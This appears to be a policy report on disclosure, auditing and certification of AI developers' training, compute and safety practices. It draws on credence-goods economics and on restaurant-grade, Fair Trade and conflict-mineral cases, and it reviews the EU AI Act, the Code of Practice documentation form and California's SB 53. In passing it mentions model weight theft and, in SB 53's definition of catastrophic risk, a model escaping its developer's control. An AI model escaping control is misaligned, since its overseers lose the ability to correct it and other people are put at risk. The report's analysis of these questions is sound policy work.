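# Disclosure and Certification of AI Developers' Training, Compute and Safety Practices for Buyers

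## What buyers can and cannot see of how an AI model was made

Companies that train general-purpose AI models sell access to them to hospitals, ministries, banks and individuals. Buyers can try the finished model, but they cannot see the data and computing power used to make it, the developer's unpublished tests, or the developer's precautions against theft and misuse. These are the model's production conditions, as distinct from its properties as a product. Several governments now require developers to disclose some of them, and researchers have proposed that outside bodies check the disclosures and certify developers that meet a standard. Such schemes are meant to work by helping buyers recognise careful developers and so favour them.

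Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters and shortlists two. Its staff run both on 500 old cases, with the patients' names removed, and doctors mark the drafts. The models make about the same number of errors, refuse the same improper requests and cost the same. One developer kept its model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can run) on closely guarded machines, invited outsiders to test the model before release, and delayed the release by a month when they found a fault. The other developer did none of this. The hospital cannot tell from the letters which developer took these precautions, and a ministry buying a model to sort benefit claims would be in the same position.

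### What a trial reaches and what it misses

The hospital's trial is still worth running because it tests the model on the work it will do, and nobody else is likely to run it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models for dangerous weaknesses, but the business publication Raconteur points out that it does not assess how a model will affect a particular organisation. Responsibility stays with the organisation that deploys the model. Published scores also have a defect, since a model that saw a test's questions during training will score well on that test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it scored adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A private trial avoids this problem because the hospital's own case files were never on the public internet.

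The hospital's trial results can go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists changes that a developer can make around a model without retraining it: new hidden instructions, a looser filter, access to a new tool, or a rule that sends some users' requests to a different model. Any of these can change how the product behaves, and the hospital would have to repeat its trial to notice.

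Repetition would not show how the model was made, however. A buyer cannot tell from the letters whether the developer trained the model on patients' records, on books it had no licence for, or on earlier customers' conversations. The letters also don't show the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. AI21 Labs, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024; a machine performing a trillion operations a second would need about 19,000 years to do as many. Training compute gives a rough idea of the scale of the effort, but not of whether the model is safe. Laws use it, sometimes together with revenue, to identify frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues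 prefer to define them by performance, as developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

Buyers can read two kinds of document about a developer's testing and safety rules. A safety framework sets out the developer's own rules for finding and limiting severe risks, such as which test results would make it delay a release. A system card is published with a model and reports that model's tests and safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often leave out how the testers worked, and some mention outside evaluators only in general terms or do not name them. Readers can rarely tell the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Some of these gaps have a good reason. Developers withhold details of how a model might help someone build a chemical or biological weapon because publishing them could assist that misuse,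 so more publication would fill only some of the gaps.

The security of the weights is even harder to judge from outside. A developer can protect its public service well with passwords, usage limits and monitoring, yet leave the machines that store the weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Developers also use models internally that no customer sees, such as research versions, preview builds for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so the model the hospital is considering may behave better than the developer's other models.

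Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or promote auditing, so they have an interest in concluding that public information is inadequate. Wan and colleagues, who come mostly from universities, reached a similar conclusion, though one researcher, Rishi Bommasani, worked on both studies. They scored each company on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, and the companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle.

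Part of the fall from 58 may come from the index itself, because the team rewrote many of the indicators for 2025. Part of it is real, since AI21 Labs disclosed its FLOP figure in 2024 but not in 2025. The scores also apply to a particular generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index measures only how much a company discloses, so a developer could score well by describing poor practices in full.

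### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. Clothes are a search good because the buyer can inspect them before paying. Wine is an experience good because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose relevant quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

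*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two situations covered by the term "credence good". In the first, the buyer does not know what he needs. A motorist, for example, can tell that his car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but never observes whether he got it. The standard examples concern how the good was produced: organic food, tuna caught with dolphin-friendly methods, and electricity from low-emission plants. Two tins of tuna can be identical even if only one was caught with such methods. The paper studies the first situation, but production conditions belong mainly to the second.

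A single product can have all three kinds of quality. The price of the hospital's model is a search quality. Its accuracy on discharge letters is an experience quality, though the trial lets the hospital judge it before buying. The credence qualities are how the developer trained, tested and guarded the model.

The fit is imperfect in two respects. First, leaks, lawsuits and thefts sometimes reveal how a model was made. But the hospital can infer little from a year without incidents, because severe failures are rare and weak security can cause harm far from the hospital. Second, the hospital shares some of the motorist's trouble. A tuna buyer knows roughly what a dolphin-friendly net is for, but few hospital managers know how much testing is enough for a model of a given power. Telling them how much testing the developer did will not help unless somebody also supplies a standard to compare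 it with.

In *How Labeling of Safety and Process Attributes Affects Markets for Food* (1998), the agricultural economist Julie Caswell described the remedy for food, a truthful label that turns a credence quality into a search quality, which shoppers can read before paying. She added that ensuring the label is truthful often takes a reputable certifier, because shoppers cannot check the claim themselves. In *Interaction Between Food Attributes in Markets*, Grolleau and Caswell (2006) raise a possible substitute, in which buyers judge the hidden quality by a checkable one that they believe goes together with it. A hospital might take a model's sensible refusals as a sign of a careful developer, but that inference fails in the imaginary purchase because both models refuse the same requests.

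Caswell distinguishes two reasons a buyer might care how a product was made, which public debate tends to conflate. The process may change the product itself, or it may affect other people, animals or the environment without changing the product. *Economics of Labeling*, by Teisl and Roe, makes a similar distinction between characteristics that matter in use, such as taste and nutrition, and moral or environmental aspects of manufacture. Both reasons apply to AI models, but not equally. Errors in the training data could affect the hospital's own patients, while stolen weights would more probably hurt strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack that the thief carries out with the model. A hospital that considers only its patients therefore has reason to pay for clean data and much less reason to pay for secure weights.

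### Disclosure, audit, certification, accreditation and labels

Much of the vocabulary for checking such claims comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. For example, an egg farmer who writes on her website that her hens live outdoors has made a disclosure, which is a statement about her own practice. ISO/IEC call a formal statement of this kind a declaration. If she pays a consultant to inspect the farm and controls the consultant's work, the inspection is still her own activity under the standard's definitions, so it doesn't make her statement independent.

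In an audit, an outsider checks an organization against written rules. An auditor of an egg farm, for example, might count the hens and compare egg sales with feed bills. ISO/IEC require the auditor to know the rules before starting, and use "verification" for the narrower task of confirming that a statement is true. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to undergo both audits and verification, done by people with access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels to show how far a reader can trust the results.

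Certification is a written statement by an independent body that the farm meets the free-range standard. The statement alone does not give the buyer a legal guarantee. In accreditation, a recognised body examines the certifier and confirms that it is competent and impartial. ISO says on its website that accreditation is not compulsory. ISO does not certify companies itself, so a company with a certificate to an ISO standard got it from another body, which may or may not be accredited.

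A label is a short, standard mark for buyers, like "free range" on a box of eggs. It may be backed by a certificate from an accredited body or only by the producer's own claim, and it can look the same in both cases.

### Who takes part

The hospital may never deal with the developer. It is likely to buy letter-writing software from a downstream provider, a company that builds another developer's model into its own product, and anything the hospital learns about how the model was made then comes through that company. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of the downstream provider fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

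| Party | Part in the purchase | Usual source of knowledge about production conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and decides when to release it | Its own records and staff |
| Downstream provider | Builds the model into a product | Public documents and its contract with the developer |
| Public purchaser | Buys with public money, under procurement rules | Suppliers' answers to its tender questions |
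| Business customer | Buys for its own operations | Contract terms and sales material |
| Consumer | Uses an app or a subscription | Public documents, if anything |
| Insurer | Prices and covers losses that AI causes | Statements from the company seeking cover, and audits where they exist |
| Regulator | Enforces legal duties | Whatever the law entitles it to demand |
| Auditor | Examines the developer's claims and practices | Whatever access the developer or the law grants |

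A purchaser may also send its own inspectors to a supplier. ISO/IEC call this a second-party activity because the inspector has a user's interest in the result. A large defence ministry might be able to do this with an AI developer, but a single hospital lacks the specialists and the bargaining power.

### From a developer's claim to a buyer's decision

The hospital's choice rewards the careful developer only if several conditions all hold. The disclosure must be relevant to the risk in question. An exact FLOP figure does not help a buyer who wants to know who can copy the weights, and a favourable finding about one product can mislead if the developer's internal models are the dangerous ones.

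The disclosure must also be true, and someone with access and competence must have checked it. Without that check, the hospital cannot tell an honest claim from a false one, and a careless developer can make the same claim at lower cost. This problem is central to the economics of disclosure.

Buyers also have to understand what developers disclose. A procurement officer may learn less from a long system card than from a one-line certification mark, although the mark omits most of what an expert would want to know.

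The buyer also has to care enough to pay more or accept a weaker product. Food companies have bet that shoppers will pay more for safety. Caswell recounts that when Michael Foods of Minneapolis began test-marketing eggs pasteurised in the shell in 1996, it suggested a price of $1.39 a dozen, while ordinary large eggs averaged $0.85. The suggested price doesn't show whether shoppers paid it. Pasteurising also protects the person who eats the egg, whereas guarding a model's weights mostly protects people other than the buyer, so it is harder to sell.

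Last, the purchase has to be large enough to change what the developer does. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $50 million a year, and the developer keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. Profit alone will justify the precaution only if at least $200 million of yearly sales depend on it. One hospital's contract will be far smaller than that, but the combined contracts of many buyers asking for the same precaution might be large enough.

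A regulator needs a relevant, true and checked disclosure as much as the hospital does, but it does not need the later conditions to hold, because it can act on the disclosure without buying anything. Can mandatory disclosure and third-party certification make enough of these conditions hold at once for buyers, public purchasers and regulators to reward the safer developers?

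## When disclosure leads a market to reward safety

Buyers who cannot see how careful a seller is will pay careful and careless sellers the same. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what follows in the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Owners know whether their cars are sound but buyers do not, so all the cars sell for one price, which reflects their average quality. That price is too low for owners of sound cars, so they keep them. The average quality of the cars on sale then falls, the price falls with it, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw as well.

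This process can continue until no cars sell. Suppose car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each owner values their car at that many dollars, and a buyer who could see its quality would pay up to 50% more, so every sale could benefit both sides. At a price of $60, only owners who value their cars at $60 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $30 to its owner and $45 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $60. At $40, the average car is worth $30 to a buyer, which is again less than the price. The same is true at every price above zero, so the market closes even though buyers would want the cars if they could see their quality. Akerlof's own example has this form.

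The market for AI models will not collapse, because buyers can test much of what they pay for. Only the qualities they cannot test will suffer. In the hospital's hypothetical purchase, the developer that held back its model for a month bears a cost that its rival avoids. Both charge the same price, so the careful developer ends the year with less money for its next model.

### Why silence can count against a seller

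The obvious remedy for sellers of good products is to prove their quality. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers of 1981, worked out what follows if proof is free and nobody can fake it. Suppose again that quality runs from 0 to 100 and buyers pay for the quality they expect. If every seller stays silent, the price is 50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. Buyers then know that the silent sellers are below 50 and offer them 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose. The offer keeps halving until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unravelling. It requires no law and no investigation by buyers, who only have to treat silence as a sign of low quality.

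Proof usually costs something, in auditors' fees, staff time or lost secrets. Let c be the cost of disclosure, and let t be the quality of the seller who is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If he discloses, he receives t and pays c, leaving t − c. If he stays silent, buyers know only that his quality is between 0 and t, so they pay the average, t/2. He is indifferent when t − c = t/2, so t = 2c. If disclosure costs 15, every seller with quality below 30 stays silent.

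| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | Price a silent seller receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 5 | Everyone below 10 | 5 |
| 15 | Everyone below 30 | 15 |
| 30 | Everyone below 60 | 30 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

A mandatory disclosure law changes nothing for sellers whose products are worth more than 30, since they would disclose anyway. It affects only those who would otherwise stay silent, so its value depends on whether they can improve their products. If they can't, the law mostly wastes money. Buyers already pay 15 for these products, which is their average worth, and the law makes each seller spend 15 on proof.

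If sellers can change their quality, the law gives the worst of them a reason to improve. Without it, a silent seller who improves from quality 10 to 20 still receives 15, because nobody can see the improvement. Under the law, his price rises from 10 to 20, so he will improve if doing so costs less than 10. If it costs 6, the gain is 4, which is less than the 15 he spends on disclosure. On these numbers, the law is worth having only if the improvement also protects people outside the sale, or if a standard form makes disclosure much cheaper.

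Disclosure by some sellers also lowers what buyers will pay the rest. In the example, a seller of quality 29 would receive 50 if nobody could disclose, but receives only 15 once the better sellers do. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim show that certification can lower overall welfare when it is costly, or when it is free but quite inaccurate, because it reduces the average quality of uncertified goods and some good producers may leave the market as a result. A small AI developer with sound practices could leave for this reason if it cannot afford an audit.

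### Where AI developers depart from the theory

In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review the theory and evidence and treat the absence of unravelling as something to explain. AI developers fit this pattern, since the low scores in the index by Wan and colleagues mean that non-disclosure is common among companies that still sell models.

Sellers cannot lie in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, which is the biggest difference from the AI market. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, note that competitors can copy a claim about any credence quality at no extra cost. Buyers then learn nothing from whether a seller makes the claim, and they go back to paying a price based on average quality. Disclosure by AI developers is therefore unlikely to lead the market to reward safety until somebody checks it.

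Developers can also have good reasons not to disclose. A developer with an unusually good training method loses more by publishing it than one with an ordinary method, and careful developers withhold details that might help someone build a weapon. A buyer who treated every omission as a bad sign would misjudge both. Some good sellers also stay silent to look confident. *Incomplete Disclosure*, a study of restaurants under a voluntary grading system, found evidence that the better A-grade restaurants chose not to display their grades in order to set themselves apart, while weaker A-grade and stronger B-grade restaurants displayed theirs.

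The theory also assumes that sellers know the quality of their product and that buyers know they know it. But an AI developer may never have tested whether its model can help with a cyberattack. If the law requires it to publish every result it has, a developer that fears a bad result can skip the test and truthfully report that it has nothing to disclose. A disclosure law therefore has to require testing as well as publication.

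### Harm that falls on strangers

Verified disclosure is not enough to make a market reward safety if buyers would bear little of the harm that safety prevents. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability). If buyers would suffer 10% of that harm, the precaution is worth $5 million to them, so they will pay at most $5 million extra, even with perfect, free and fully verified information. The developer will not spend $10 million to earn $5 million, and the world loses a net benefit of $40 million.

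A precaution pays for itself in the market only if the buyers' share of the harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the harm it prevents, which here is 10/50, or 20%. Some of a developer's precautions can pass this test while others fail. For the hospital, clean training data may well pass, but secure weights probably fail.

Even the $5 million figure may be too high. A thief who steals the weights can attack any hospital, including those that bought a different model. The developer's security depends on what thousands of other customers do, so a hospital that pays extra for the well-guarded model hardly reduces its own risk, and each buyer can leave the payment to the others.

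Buyers may, however, care about harm to strangers. In the example, people other than the buyers suffer $45 million of the harm, and the buyers are $5 million short of covering the cost. They would make up the difference if they valued each dollar of harm to a stranger at about 11 cents. This requires little altruism, but whether real buyers have that much is an empirical question. A national government buying for its own departments starts closer to that level because many of the strangers are its citizens.

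### What the disclosure leaves out

Disclosure can also make safety worse by drawing effort towards whatever buyers see. For example, a developer might spend $5 million on outside testing, which it must report, and $5 million on securing its model weights, which it does not have to report. Each prevents $25 million of expected harm. If the developer moves the security money into testing, where the second $5 million prevents only $8 million more, its published record improves but expected harm rises by $17 million.

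Phillip Leslie, an economist who studied restaurant grades, warned that medical insurers might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria were not the right ones (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Something similar happened with published results for heart surgery. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that these report cards lowered social welfare because of the way hospitals selected patients (cited in Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, 2019). Surgeons can improve their figures by operating better or by avoiding the sickest people, and readers may not be able to tell which they did. Similarly, an AI developer that reports how many safety tests its model passed can improve its results by making the model safer or by choosing easier tests.

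Disclosure has had uneven effects in other markets. Ho and colleagues also cite research on nursing homes, where ratings led patients to better homes but only minimally, and on schools, where grades moved house prices for a while and then lost much of their effect. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2015) found that a "top rated seller" badge on eBay's British site raised demand most where few competitors had one, where the market was crowded, and where the seller had a short record. The largest AI developers are few and well known, so a certificate might help a newcomer more than it helps them.

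### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known success of disclosure is Los Angeles County's hygiene grades for restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera film of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but the county had not required restaurants to show customers the results. An inspector starts from 100 points and deducts a set number for each fault, such as 5 for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. Below 70, the restaurant displays its score instead of a letter.

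*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie 2003) uses records of every inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998 and confidential sales-tax records of individual restaurants' quarterly revenue. Two features of the scheme helped isolate its effect. Inspectors came at random times, so some restaurants received a card months before others. The county's 88 incorporated cities could each decide whether to adopt the rule, so for a time some restaurants had to display their card while others had a choice.

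Average scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, but most of that rise had other causes. The county changed its scoring method in July 1997, which alone added about 8 points. After accounting for these changes, Jin and Leslie attributed 4.4 points, or 5.3%, to compulsory cards.

Customers responded too. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene did. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average one, but by only 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and it fell by 1% at those with a C. Displaying the grades let owners profit from good hygiene. This worked partly because poor hygiene harmed the diners themselves, which gave them good reason to check the grade.

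Restaurants that could choose whether to display their card provide a partial test of unravelling. Their scores rose by 3.9%, nearly as much as the 5.3% rise where display was compulsory, as one would expect if customers already treated a missing card as a bad sign. The revenue results fit less well, because Jin and Leslie found no significant difference in revenue effects between restaurants with an A, a B or a C where display was voluntary. They suggest that customers had heard in the news about a compulsory scheme and assumed that a restaurant without a card had not been inspected yet, which allowed owners with poor grades to withhold their cards without arousing suspicion. Many owners also expected display to become compulsory soon, and Jin and Leslie warn against taking their results as strong evidence for or against unravelling.

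Higher scores may not mean cleaner kitchens. After the cards were introduced, many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. Jin and Leslie think the most plausible explanation is that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found related problems elsewhere, which the Transparency Policy Project summarises as inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

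Jin and Leslie used hospital admissions to test whether the kitchens had improved. They compared admissions for food-related illnesses in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders, and estimated that compulsory grade cards had cut food-related admissions by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the health result in 61% of the debates they could identify.

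Ho and colleagues had assumed the result was sound, but found the problem while planning their own trial in Seattle. They extended the five years of hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state. The longer record showed a huge outbreak of salmonella in Southern California, which peaked in 1994 and 1995. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg farm. The outbreak was fading across the whole region by 1998, and the original data began too late to show it.

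Orange County, just south of Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades, yet its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades that year, and found effects of the same size. They also found a fault in the statistical model, which assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses had followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When they removed that assumption and used the rest of Southern California for comparison, the estimated effect of the grades disappeared.

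Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They confirmed that hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell markedly relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. A rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found that adding just two earlier years of data removed the effect.

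The critics have the stronger argument. For the spillover to explain the figures, window cards in Los Angeles would have had to reduce salmonella more in Orange County than in Los Angeles itself. But Ho and colleagues criticize only the health result. They did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, and they say they offer no evidence against those findings. Later work in San Francisco supports the finding that customers respond. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp began to post hygiene scores, people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. An explicit warning cut it by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to receive a second.

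Los Angeles therefore provides good evidence that a simple, compulsory mark can change where customers spend their money, but much weaker evidence that it made anyone safer. Similarly, a certificate for AI developers could change which of them win contracts while the certified developers learn only how to pass.

### Fair Trade coffee

Restaurant customers were protecting their own health. Fair Trade coffee is a closer parallel to securing a model's weights, because the label describes how the producer works and the benefit goes to someone other than the buyer. Certified farmers receive a guaranteed minimum price and a premium, and the rules forbid forced and child labour, but shoppers can't detect any of this from the coffee itself.

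In a 2006 survey of American coffee buyers, more than 75% said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade. People like to give generous answers to such questions, so Hainmueller and colleagues tested what shoppers did with their own money at 26 stores of a New England grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They used the two best-selling coffees sold loose from bins, both of which were already certified. In the first test, they put a Fair Trade label on the bins at some times and a generic label at others, to separate the effect of the message about farmers from the effect of having any label. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label at the same price.

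The second test raised the price of the labelled coffees. When the more expensive coffee went up by 8%, shoppers bought about as much as before. When the cheaper one went up by 9%, the quantity sold fell by 30% as shoppers switched to unlabelled alternatives. The store's revenue from the cheaper coffee would have fallen by about 24%, since it sold 70% of the old quantity at 109% of the old price.

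Some buyers value a production condition that benefits only strangers, and they act on it when they trust the certifier. Most of the effect in this experiment came when the certified coffee cost shoppers nothing extra. The imaginary hospital is also choosing between two equally good models at the same price, so a credible certificate might well decide its choice. Once the careful developer raises its price to recover the cost of its precautions, the coffee results suggest that it would keep some customers and lose many others. It is uncertain how closely a hospital spending its budget resembles shoppers spending a few dollars.

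Americans spent about $1.4 billion on Fair Trade products in 2011, or less than $5 each, and Fair Trade had a little over 3% of retail coffee sales. Other labels have affected larger markets. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a study of supermarket records in which canned tuna gained a substantially larger share of the market for tinned fish and meat after the dolphin-safe label appeared in April 1990. The sales figures don't establish in either case that producers changed their practices. For Fair Trade, Hainmueller and colleagues describe the existing research on benefits to farmers as crude, partly because farmers who seek certification may already differ from those who don't.

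### Conflict minerals

American law has also tried disclosure for a harm that falls almost entirely on people far from the buyer. More than 100 armed groups operate in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and some finance themselves by selling or taxing minerals. Under the Dodd-Frank Act and a 2012 rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold must ask where the metal came from, file a report and, in some circumstances, investigate their supply chain. The law does not forbid them to buy from mines that fund armed groups. A company that discovers it has done so must report the purchase but faces no penalty, as Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. Any pressure to change must therefore come from customers, investors and public opinion.

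Congress asked its audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review the results. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. Its statistical analysis associated the rule with a spread of violence in some areas, which International Trade Today's *GAO Report* (2024) identifies as those around certain small gold mines. The same article says that the rule seems to have reduced the number of workers in the region's tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and that this may have driven violence. A company that cannot trace its metal can protect its reputation by buying from another country, and miners then lose their work even if no armed group controlled their mine.

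These findings are less certain than those from the grocery stores, because nobody assigned the rule to some districts at random and wars have many causes. The SEC disagreed with some findings and criticised parts of the method. GAO made adjustments, which it says did not materially alter the results. It also credits the rule with encouraging more transparent sourcing and making the problem better known abroad.

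The filings contain less information than their number suggests. In 2014, 1,321 companies filed, and the number fell to 1,005 by 2022 before rising again in 2023. GAO estimates that 62% of the companies that investigated their suppliers in 2023 could not determine where their minerals came from, up from 53% in the previous year's review. Minerals are hard to trace because a manufacturer may have hundreds of suppliers, smugglers move gold across borders, and smelters mix metal from many mines. A company can comply in full by describing its inquiries and reporting that they failed. Customers then have no way to reward companies with clean supply chains, because most of the companies that investigated do not know whether their own supply chains are clean.

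Training data can pass through a similar chain. A developer may buy text from a broker who assembled it from other collections, whose makers copied it from websites without recording the owners. If a law requires the developer to disclose its data sources, it may truthfully reply that it cannot trace many of them. The hospital would then learn that the developer's records are poor, but not whether the model was trained on somebody's medical file.

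## What AI developers must disclose, and to whom

Much of what AI developers must now disclose goes to a smaller audience than American companies' conflict-minerals reports, which any customer can read. The European Union's AI Act imposes separate duties towards the public, downstream providers and the authorities. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to give some information to the public and some to state officials. What the hospital can learn about its two shortlisted models depends on whether the developer has to record each fact and who receives it.

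### The European Union

Article 53 of the AI Act covers developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The law firm Kennedys lists three duties. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give downstream providers the information they need and publish a summary of its training content. Annex XI lists what the documentation for the authorities must include, and the shorter Annex XII lists what downstream providers must receive.

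The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The AI Office can enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains.

The public summary is the only one of the three documents that the hospital can count on seeing. Developers fill in a template that sorts training data by origin, such as public datasets, private datasets from third parties, pages collected from the web, users' data, and synthetic data made by another model. For web pages, they must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. The hospital could check whether a patients' forum is on that list, but not whether the developer used a particular patient's posts or removed the names first.

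The act imposes stricter duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are those trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP and others that the Commission designates for their reach and capability. AI21 Labs' 2024 model used about a seventeenth of that compute. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The act also requires the Commission to publish a list of these models, but a buyer would learn from it only that a model is large or influential.

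### What customers receive under the Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) shows most clearly which information is meant for which recipients. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, where boxes beside each item mark whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Signing the code is voluntary, and it is not conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the EU AI Act.

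| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training time | Number of days | One of four ranges | No |
| Number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
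| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main steps and choices in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kinds of source the data came from | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checks for illegal or unsuitable data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intended or forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
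| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The form gives customers the information they need to connect the model to their own software, but little about how the developer made it. If a developer used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Office could see that figure, a national authority could see 10²⁵, and a customer would see no figure. Customers learn whether the data included web pages or users' data, but two developers can tick the same boxes even if one was much more careful than the other. The description of how each developer cleaned its data, which has a recommended length of 300 words, is more useful for comparing them.

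Authorities receive their part of the form only on request. The AI Office must state a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for items that are strictly necessary for its work. National authorities must go through the AI Office. A developer could therefore complete the form and keep most of it in its own files for years. The form directs developers to give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request. Downstream providers can also ask for anything else they need to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and a signatory should answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances.

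The code defines downstream providers as companies that *intend* to build the model into a system, so the hospital's software supplier could request the information from both developers before choosing between them. The hospital would not qualify unless it built the system itself. The supplier may not be allowed to share the answers with the hospital, because everyone who receives information from the form has to respect its confidentiality.

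The form also has no entry for the security of model weights or safety test results. Developers of systemic-risk models document their testing under the code's safety and security chapter, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under that chapter, signatories publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

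### California's public reports

California requires developers to tell the public more about safety and less about how they build their models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later training of an existing model, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

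The act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. The act does not cover errors in discharge letters, even if they harm patients.

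A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does next, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons. The hospital can therefore see when one of its two developers relaxes a rule, which matters because publishing a framework used to be voluntary.

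The two frameworks are harder to compare because the act does not prescribe a format or a common danger threshold, even though the Legislature found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Each developer must describe its own approach. A developer would comply whether it set its threshold at a model that gives a biologist modest help or at one that lets a beginner make a weapon.

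Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. If the hospital compared the two developers' system cards, some of the required statements would help it choose, though none comes with proof.

| Statement in the system card | Use for comparing developers |
|---|---|
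| Languages, types of output, release date | Easy to compare, but the hospital's own trial shows most of this |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Useful: a restriction on medical use could rule a model out |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Useful if the card names them and describes their access, which the act does not require |
| Results of catastrophic-risk assessments | Weak, because each developer picks its own tests and thresholds |
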